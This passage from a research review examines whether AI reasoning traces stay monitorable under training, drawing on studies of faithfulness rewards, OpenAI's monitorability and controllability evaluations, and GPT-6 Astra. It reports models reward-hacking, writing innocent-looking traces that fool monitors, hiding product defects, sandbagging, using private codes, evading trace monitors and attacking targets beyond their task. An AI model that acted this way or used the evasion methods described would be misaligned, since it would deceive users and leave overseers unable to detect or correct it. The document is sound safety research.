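The common objection is that a measure stops being reliable once a model is trained on it, because the model can learn to raise the score without improving what the score stands for. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises developers to avoid, where appropriate, training traces for any purpose other than better outputs and actions.

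Researchers can check this objection for each reward separately. If a reward has improved the traces and not just the score, gains should also appear on measures, questions or influences not used in training. Researchers also need to check accuracy.

### Rewards that emptied the trace

The objection has proved right for some rewards. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of logic and number puzzle, adding scores for causal dependence to the usual outcome reward. Two of these scores reward the model if cutting its trace short changes its answer or the answer's probability. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had proposed one of the two, CIR, as a remedy for empty traces.

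The model could raise both scores by putting less into its traces. If a trace contains little of use, the answer is close to a guess and is likely to change when the model has to answer again from a shortened trace. With CIR as a reward, traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the outcome reward alone, and only 30% of the CIR-trained model's traces explicitly derived the answer. Its accuracy on new kinds of puzzle was 34.2%, lower than before training.

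A third score rewards the model if its answer changes after a mistake is planted in the trace. A model that corrects the mistake loses the reward, so training discouraged checking. On Countdown, 31% of steps were trial calculations, compared with 80% with the outcome reward.

CIR looked better in the earlier experiments, which used different models and tasks, so whether the reward helps or does harm may depend on the setting.

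### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues designed their own reward, CRoS, to avoid this problem by changing the order of the steps and leaving their content alone. If the answer follows from an argument, it should become less likely when the argument is out of order. The method has four stages:

1. A program splits the trace into lines and shuffles them twice, rejecting orders too close to the original.
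2. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely the answer is after the original trace and after each shuffled one.
3. The score is the answer's log-probability after the original, minus the average after the shuffled versions. For longer answers, these are averages per token.
4. The program ranks the right answers to each question by score. The lowest loses 0.3 from its reward, the highest gains 0.3, and the others fall evenly in between.

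Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8 after the original trace, and 0.4 and 0.2 after two shuffled ones. The score is ln 0.8 − (ln 0.4 + ln 0.2)/2 = 1.04. If four rollouts are right, their rewards are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, not counting a small bonus for correct formatting. A wrong answer gets no bonus for its trace, so every right answer has a higher reward than any wrong one with the same formatting.

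The table compares the rewards. The first column gives accuracy on five kinds of puzzle that were not in training. The second gives CoT-Pass@K, which counts only right answers with valid traces, averaged over five values of K from 1 to 128. The third shows how often a trace mentioned the influence of a planted hint that had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | CoT-Pass@K (%) | Hint admitted (%) |
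|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.8 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| With CIR | 34.2 | 38.6 | 10.7 |
| With planted mistakes | 43.0 | 41.2 | 16.1 |
| With CRoS | 46.8 | 43.4 | 34.0 |

CRoS therefore passes the test that CIR fails. The hint result is the most striking because the training puzzles contained no hints. Under a stricter count that required the trace to explicitly name the hint or its source, the figure was 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the outcome reward.

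The gain in accuracy is less certain. These figures come from 100 questions per puzzle, and with 500 per puzzle, CRoS's lead over the outcome reward shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3 (44.9% against 43.6%). On the kinds of puzzle used in training, both scored 34.5%. With the larger Gemma-3-12B, CRoS averaged 53.6% on new puzzles across five levels of difficulty, compared with 50.6% for the outcome reward.

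CRoS also made the model easier to influence. On a sycophancy test with the same four kinds of hint, it scored 0.218, compared with 0.139 with the outcome reward and 0.106 before training. It was also less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is more likely to carry whatever it writes there into its answer.

This weakens the hint result. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which the model followed a hint, and the two tests are comparable, we can multiply that score by the share of traces that did not mention the hint. By this estimate, the model followed a hint without mentioning it in about 11% of answers with the outcome reward and 14% with CRoS. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from separate tests, but it shows that mentioning hints more often does not guarantee less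 hidden influence.

What CRoS rewards also differs from what it is meant to encourage. The frozen copy receives only text, so its score cannot reflect whether the model being trained used the trace. Traces A and C in the pens example have the same words, so they would get the same score if they were long enough for CRoS, which leaves out traces of fewer than four lines. The hint results suggest that training changed the model's behaviour anyway, although the reward does not require this change.

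### Closing the route round the trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward alone and changes how the model learns from it. When a transformer writes its answer, it can draw on the trace, but it can also draw directly on the question. Ordinary training strengthens whichever route leads to reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests four ways to favour the route through the trace:

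- **Update mask:** while the program calculates the update, the answer tokens cannot draw directly on the question.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer tokens can still draw on the question, but the update cannot strengthen that link.
- **CoT Gradient:** only token positions in the trace contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- **FACT:** the program disturbs the model's internal representation of the question and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

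With the update mask, for example, training can make the answer 8 more likely only through what the trace contains. It can strengthen the step from "4 × 2 = 8" to the answer, but not a direct link from "12 pens" to 8. The model generates its rollouts as usual, with the question in its context.

The first test used the arithmetic problems with a professor's guess as an unreliable hint. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemma3-1B seldom mentioned the guess it had learned to follow. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it clearly more accurate when the guess was wrong.

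A trace could mention the guess without the answer depending on it, so *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also measures the effect of changing the number in the guess, either in the question or in the trace. The score is the effect of changing the trace minus the effect of changing the question, divided by their sum. If changing the trace shifts the answer probabilities by 3 units and changing the question shifts them by 1, the score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Under ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, meaning that the answer depended more on the question than on the trace. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero.

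In the second test, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs, but its reward depended only on tests it could see. It learned to pass them with a table of the expected outputs. None of the methods prevented this, and accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% with every method. Traces from ordinary training and the gradient mask almost never revealed the trick. Traces from the other three methods revealed it much more often, and CoT Gradient was the most consistent.

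The third test is the best evidence against the objection. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then evaluated on problems with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and both models followed the hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, traces became less likely to mention a hint when the answer followed it. With CoT Gradient, the rate of mention stayed at about 90% by the looser of two counts and was stable by the stricter one. The model trained with CoT Gradient therefore disclosed a kind of influence that was absent from its training.

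The model has no score to exploit here, which may be why the gains carried over. However, the two masks took too much compute to be practical for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the evidence on unseen hints covers only CoT Gradient.

### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model answers a question with 8 half the time and 9 half the time. Someone who sees only the question faces 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin. Now suppose that after half of the traces the model answers 8 nine times out of ten, and after the other half it answers 9 nine times out of ten. A reader who has the trace is left with

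−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the trace has supplied 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn this quantity into a reward. GRPO already samples several traces for each question, in their case 16, so the program can compare the answer's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all 16:

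score = log π(y | x, z) − log [ (1/16) · Σ_k π(y | x, z_k) ]

In the example, with eight traces of each kind, the average probability of 8 is 0.5. A rollout that answers 8 after a trace that favours 8 scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. One that answers 9 after the same trace scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The first happens nine times as often as the second, so the average score is again 0.53 bits. In training, the program divides the score by the length of the answer, rescales it and caps it. It needs no reference answer, labelled examples of bad behaviour or monitor.

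Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this is not sufficient. The trace may predict parts of the output that are irrelevant to the monitor's task, such as the variable names in a program, and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

They tested the reward on three tasks with loopholes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could pass a programming task by hard-coding two known tests, or a mathematics task by giving any negative number. In the third task, a version of the model specialised in code had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and could pass by writing trivial statements that compiled. They also made honesty harder by rewarding the model whenever a monitor that read its trace judged that it was not cheating.

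Without the mutual-information reward, the model learned to cheat on all three tasks while writing innocent-looking traces. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, it did so even without a reward for fooling the monitor, which agrees with Yan and Hewitt's results on faulty rewards. With the new reward, the model stopped cheating on the programming task, never started on the mathematics task, and cheated less on the Lean task. The monitor's accuracy on the programming and mathematics tasks stayed about as high as when training used the true labels to reward traces that the monitor judged correctly, but it did not stay as high on Lean.

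Accuracy can overstate how well the monitor detects cheating, though, because once a model has stopped cheating, a monitor that clears every rollout is always right. Such a monitor would get no credit under g-mean², since it never catches any cheating. These results are therefore better evidence that the reward prevented cheating than that the traces would have exposed it.

A further experiment has the same difficulty. GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented company documents to hide product defects from customers and to keep the deception out of its trace. At first it denied the defect in 75.7% of cases. After 200 training steps with a mutual-information reward and a penalty for moving too far from its earlier answers, it disclosed the defect every time, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%. The change in behaviour is remarkable because the reward contains nothing about honesty,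 but it also meant that the monitor reached 100% accuracy when there was no deception left to detect.

### Restoring what compression removed

The same reward can also repair traces after a length penalty. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then continued with the mutual-information reward and a penalty on changes to its answers. GPT-5-mini judged *coverage*, meaning whether the trace contained the reasoning needed to reproduce the output, on a scale from 0 to 1:

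| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1,221 |
| After length training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 316 |
| Then mutual information, stronger penalty | 0.47 | 0.81 | 448 |
| Then mutual information, weaker penalty | 0.46 | 0.86 | 886 |

Coverage was not part of the reward, so this is a gain on a separate measure. Accuracy stayed the same within the margin of error. The questions are less independent of the training, because they come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the main GPQA set that the length training used. Better coverage came with longer traces, and the model that recovered most of its coverage also lost most of its reduction in length.

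Side effects can be large and hard to predict. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the reward to see whether its traces would more often mention that it suspected a test. The share of traces that did so was 11.8% before training and 7.2%, 23.0% or 28.1% afterwards, depending on the strength of the penalty. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 34.2% to between 5% and 12%, although nothing in the reward favoured refusal. They could not establish whether the traces revealed suspicions the model already had or training had made it more suspicious.

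### Would restating the answer be enough?

A trace that ends with "so I will answer 8" makes the answer highly predictable without explaining it. It would score as well as a full derivation, or better if the derivation left any doubt about the answer. Anwar and colleagues accept that the reward could in principle push traces towards copies of the output, but they did not see this happen. They conjecture that this is because language models naturally tend to reason step by step in their traces, and because the answer is not yet fixed when the model writes the trace, so it has nothing to copy.

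The first conjecture is plausible for moderate amounts of training, but offers no protection if training gradually removes the habit. The second is weaker, because a model can write a draft answer in its trace and then repeat it. That would be harmless for some purposes, since a monitor needs to see the draft of a program that cheats on its tests. But the draft would not show why the model chose that program, and in the pens example, trace B's lucky subtraction would score the same as trace A's division.

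The maximum reward also depends on the question, because a trace can only supply information about the answer that was missing without it. A model that always answers 8 therefore scores zero, whether it divides the pens into packs as in trace A or has settled on 8 beforehand as in trace C. It could score higher only by answering less consistently, which conflicts with accuracy. Long outputs such as programs allow higher rewards because they can differ in harmless ways. Even so, when Anwar and colleagues set the cap on the reward too high in the programming task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began producing very simple traces and degenerate outputs, and fewer of its programs were correct.

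They also measured how closely mutual information tracked the monitor's accuracy during training. When the model was under pressure to fool the monitor, the two fell together, with a correlation of 0.84 on the programming task. When mutual information was itself rewarded, the correlation was only 0.19. The objection predicts this weaker correlation, but there is a more benign explanation, since two quantities that both stay high have little room to vary together.

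The clearest failure involves private codes. The program calculates the score from the model's own probabilities, so a trace that only the model can interpret can score as well as a legible one. To test this, Anwar and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for solving simple equations while persuading a monitor that its trace would lead to a wrong answer. In one of five runs with the mutual-information reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote complete, legible working. In three, it wrote traces that included mistakes, which it ignored when it answered. In the last, it wrote heavily disguised traces with by far the highest mutual information of the five, but it could no longer solve the equations. A more capable model might be able to disguise its traces and still solve them.

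### Rewards from other readers

One remedy for private codes is to have a different model read the trace. Anwar and colleagues leave this to future work, but others had already used readers in training. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics problems through a *prover-verifier game*. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model alternated between two roles, a helpful one that wrote correct solutions the verifier would accept and a deceptive one that wrote wrong solutions to fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful role's solutions, although the reward did not use human judgements. The helpful model was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers.

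Including a deceptive role partly answers the objection, because the model playing it keeps finding weaknesses in the verifier that the next round can repair. The method works only where someone can check the final answer. It makes a solution easier to verify, but doesn't show that the model reached its answer that way.

Sivakumaran and colleagues introduced *multi-listener soft execution* in 2026. According to Yu, Chen and colleagues, it rewards a trace if several "listener" models can derive consistent answers from it. A code shared with one listener would be of little use with the others. Yu, Chen and colleagues point out that this reward mainly tests whether the trace is sufficient, not whether the model depends on it. Trace C would therefore satisfy any number of listeners.

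Their own experiments suggest that this difference matters. They tested SR, which rewards traces that lead a reader to the same answer with or without the question. SR raised accuracy on new puzzles to 43.8%, two percentage points above the outcome reward, but traces mentioned the influence of hints only 13.3% of the time, compared with 18.8% under the outcome reward. A reader can follow an invented argument for the hinted answer, so rewarding traces for being easy to follow does not encourage the model to mention the hint.

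### Keeping to a source text

When a question comes with documents, a trace can also be unfaithful to those documents. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, call a step *context-faithful* if every claim in it is in the supplied text or follows from that text. This is separate from whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may misread a document and produce a trace that accurately shows its reasoning from the misreading, or it may quote the document correctly to support an answer it reached some other way.

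Pham and colleagues' benchmark has 437 traces containing 2,044 steps, each labelled by humans. The errors include invented facts, details attached to the wrong person and conclusions stronger than the text allows. Among traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so an outcome reward would have reinforced about half of them. That rate may not be typical, because they deliberately chose traces on which model judges disagreed.

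Adding step-level scores for context faithfulness to reinforcement learning reportedly improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. This reward has an advantage over most step rewards because the evidence for each step is in the supplied context. But the judge still has to interpret ordinary language, and three model judges all agreed on only 79.2% of the steps in the full collection of traces. A policy trained against one of these judges would have many doubtful cases to exploit.

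### Teaching a model to admit influences

The most direct approach is to show the model traces that admit what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues tried this in 2025 with *verbalisation fine-tuning*. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a model on traces that acknowledged when a hint in the prompt had affected the answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions where new kinds of hint pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers.

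After this training, 6% of the model's responses exploited a hint without admitting it, compared with 88% without the fine-tuning. The habit of admitting hints therefore carried over to hints that were not in the examples, and it persisted even though the reward favoured following them. Like CoT Gradient, the method made the exploitation visible but did not prevent it. Because the reward favoured wrong answers, these figures do not show how much the fine-tuning would reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks.

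The habit probably survived because an answer that followed the hint earned the same reward whether or not the trace mentioned the hint. If developers lowered the reward when a trace admitted using the hint, the model would earn more by not mentioning it, and reinforcement learning could remove the habit that the fine-tuning had taught.

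## What have developers measured in their largest models?

Researchers tested most of the rewards in the previous section on models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Only the companies can measure how the traces of their largest models change during training. OpenAI has published several sets of these measurements. Those from December 2025 were mostly reassuring, but those from late 2026 suggest that traces are becoming less useful to a monitor.

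### Thirteen tests of monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations that use the methods described earlier. In some, researchers plant an influence. They might add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or add a detail such as gender to the model's memory of a user who wants advice on money, parenting or fitness. Others use problems with only a few known solutions. For a question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, experts listed three solutions that use different theorems. The rest use behaviour that researchers can confirm from the output, such as cheating on an impossible programming task.

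The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, did much better with only the trace than with only the model's actions and final answer. It generally did best when it saw all three. Guan and colleagues concluded that most of the models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

The results varied by behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports very low scores on a test of whether models side with a user in a personal dispute. Monitors also missed cases in which a model's tools had failed but it claimed to have finished the task. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie probably takes no written reasoning, so the model need not mention it in the trace.

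Of the models compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable traces, and OpenAI's models tended to do better. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, and traces from their own family may have been easier for them to monitor. The comparison left out Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4 models because their developers give outsiders only summaries of the traces.

Guan and colleagues trained models to write less informative traces, to check that the evaluations could detect a loss of monitorability. Rewarding a model for making its later actions hard to predict from its trace lowered the scores drastically, but penalising it for mentioning three topics lowered the score on only one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow loss could therefore go unnoticed if no evaluation covers it.

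### More training, longer thinking and larger models

Guan and colleagues also tested early versions of two large models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at several points during reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes largely matched changes in trace length. Xiong and colleagues later found a similar early rise in much smaller models.

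Scores on three of the simpler evaluations did fall during o3's training. Two of these evaluations use multiple-choice questions with hints, and their scores probably fell because o3 came to write less on those questions. The third tests whether a model underperforms on purpose after being warned that it won't be deployed if it shows dangerous knowledge.

In that third case the metric may be at fault, because by the end of training the warning hardly changed o3's answers. Suppose a model answers wrongly 50% of the time without the warning and 51% of the time with it. The warning then accounts for at least 1/51 (about 2%) of the wrong answers, but a few samples could by chance double that estimate or reduce it to zero. The monitor's score depends on this estimate, so the score becomes mostly noise. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released a new method for filtering the questions, which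 makes such estimates more robust to noise.

Longer thinking generally made models easier to monitor. A person has more to search through in a long trace, such as the forty lines of trace D, but for these monitors the extra evidence seems to have outweighed the extra length.

Larger models may be harder to monitor because they do more computation for each token and can therefore do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and its traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower capability that come with using the smaller model a *monitorability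 tax*. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

Developers can also get more information by asking the model, after it has answered, whether it used a hint or did anything suspicious. These follow-up questions improved monitoring, especially when the original trace was short. The new trace that the model wrote before replying helped the monitor more than the reply itself.

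### Can a model control what its trace looks like?

A model that can control its trace might be able to keep evidence out of it. OpenAI therefore also measures *controllability*, or how well a model follows instructions about what its trace should look like. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as writing the trace only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that comply.

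The current frontier models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their traces often included remarks that the model was breaking the instruction, but the model kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring the trace raised the scores slightly. Larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, and scores fell as traces got longer.

OpenAI also measured the controllability of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, during reinforcement learning on mathematics, and found that it fell by more than a factor of ten. Together with the frontier models' low scores, this suggested that reinforcement learning might make it harder for a model to manipulate its traces.

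In November 2026, the company reported something that looks like the reverse. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The findings are easier to compare side by side:

| Date | Models followed | What OpenAI measured | Effect of reinforcement learning |
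|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max | monitorability | rises early, then mostly level |
| March 2026 | OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | controllability | falls more than tenfold |
| November 2026 | OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | controllability | can increase |

The model range in the last row comes from the business magazine Inc. Russia. The March and November findings are compatible, because one describes a single run on a small model and the other describes what can happen when training much larger ones.

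The training tasks could plausibly explain the difference. Rewarding right answers in mathematics does not reinforce obeying an instruction about lowercase letters, and training may weaken whatever tendency a model had to do so. Commercial models also learn to follow detailed instructions about their answers, and this behaviour could carry over to their traces. Based on OpenAI's stated findings, neither study tests this explanation directly.

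There is better evidence that training data can matter. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fine-tuned open-weight reasoning models on just 240 examples of traces that followed instructions. The models then followed instructions about their traces meaningfully more often, both on the test suite the instructions came from and on CoT-Control. A new model could pick up the ability in the same way if its developer trains it on text from an older model that already controls its traces. A low score therefore does not show that the ability would be hard to add.

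### Doing more without a trace

The November study also measured how well models reason without a trace. A model that can solve a problem this way has less need to write down anything a monitor could use. OpenAI found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls, that is, as the model gets better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture also improve it.

This is a harder problem for developers than a badly chosen reward, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pre-training, and progress there may weaken the pressure to write informative traces. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that perplexity and monitorability are strongly correlated and called on the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

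OpenAI describes controllability and reasoning without a trace as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. In 2025, it found that reinforcement learning had not materially harmed monitorability, but warned that larger runs might change this.

### GPT-6 Astra

The clearest sign of a change came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these controllability scores from the model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model:

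| Model | Traces that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

The scores cover only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Short traces are easier to control, so without this restriction a model that wrote less could appear more controllable. Within this range, Astra scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol and about 36 times as high as GPT-5.5 Thinking.

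Gizmodo also quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. According to The Stack, OpenAI found that Astra often wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and that more of its traces were empty or nearly empty. In some simulated attacks, it wrote no trace and only called tools, even at the highest reasoning settings.

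OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the idea that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, but fewer problems will require this as models become able to do more without a written trace.

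OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Across more than 54,000 simulated internal programming tasks, it triggered about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour. But if the warning system relies partly on traces, some of this improvement could come from traces that reveal less.

An outside test gave a less favourable result. Financial Express reports that the UK's AI Security Institute placed models in simulated computer networks and checked whether they attacked targets outside their task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces were still informative in this test, because they often showed that it had recognised the task's limits before exceeding them. Making the limits more explicit substantially reduced these attacks.

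Researchers disagree about how far Astra's architecture explains the change. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique behind the model's improved performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. This design would let the model take more consecutive steps without writing text. But The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline, and that OpenAI linked it to Astra's greater ability to work without a reasoning trace.

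The November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. OpenAI could still be right about Astra if its changes had little effect, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what they were.

The decline seems to have continued. According to OpenAI's November system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

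### Why controllability is only a proxy

High controllability doesn't show that a model hides anything. In the pens example, a model could write trace A entirely in lowercase, and a monitor would still see that the model divided the pens into packs. Following a style instruction is also easier than removing every sign of a plan from the trace while still using the trace to carry out the plan. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that in some tests the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors.

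Low controllability doesn't guarantee monitorability either. Trace C misleads its reader about where the answer came from, but a model could write it without unusual control over its wording. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a faulty reward led models to write uninformative traces without being instructed to. OpenAI warns that monitorability could fall even if controllability stays low, and says it doesn't know why its earlier models scored so low on controllability.

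Controllability can give researchers an early warning that a model is gaining the ability to deceive a monitor. Tests of real attempts at deception need a model that already makes them. Astra's controllability score rose sharply in the same model whose monitorability fell, which is some support for using the score this way, though one model can't show that the first change caused the second.

### Which graders read the trace

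OpenAI says that it does not apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models, because a grader that punishes bad intentions in a trace may teach the model to stop writing them down. Guan and colleagues nevertheless call the boundary set by this policy "porous". Rewards on the final answer can change the trace, and deliberative alignment, one of OpenAI's safety methods, includes a single round of training on traces selected by their content.

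Keeping to the policy has proved difficult. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

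Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer wrote that the investigation had removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Anthropic has had similar accidents, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The article adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on trace monitoring, so protecting the traces was not among the company's highest priorities. Anthropic's hint study measured what its models disclose but did not use OpenAI's evaluations, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable.

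Some developers reward traces on purpose. DeepSeek scored R1's traces for keeping to one language, and Naver scored its model's responses for length. Neither reward depends on whether a trace reveals misbehaviour, so neither directly trains a model to hide it. DeepSeek's learned reward model for safety is more of a concern, because it scored the trace as well as the final answer and could therefore have rewarded traces that merely looked harmless. Its learned reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer.

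Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives developers a way to track the effects of such decisions. The researchers had a language model grade existing traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The grades fell when the researchers deliberately damaged the traces. Traces from several frontier models on difficult benchmarks received high grades.

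These grades describe traces that a model writes when it has no reason to hide anything, and the researchers present them as a complement to tests with evasive models. Trace C would get full marks on both grades, because a person could follow it and reach 8. A model can therefore score high on this measure and still have the problems that OpenAI found in Astra.

### What outsiders cannot check

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, an apparently minor training setting, can change whether a model's traces match what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. A model trained without the penalty wrote traces that matched its actions, while one trained with the penalty did not.

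The penalty may have kept the trace close to the innocent text the original model would have written, while the reward changed the program that followed. There were only two runs to compare, so chance could also explain the difference. If the effect is real, the reference-model penalty can keep a trace readable while making it less truthful.

Developers of the largest models seldom publish such settings or say exactly what each grader could read. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether an uninformative trace results from optimisation pressure on the trace, a faulty reward, the architecture or a model that no longer needs to write much. Even a trace that looks candid may have been under such pressure. Redwood Research's article on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of optimisation pressure, but OpenAI's own records showed that some graders had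 read them.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 to give more access to four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo plans to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to withhold a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
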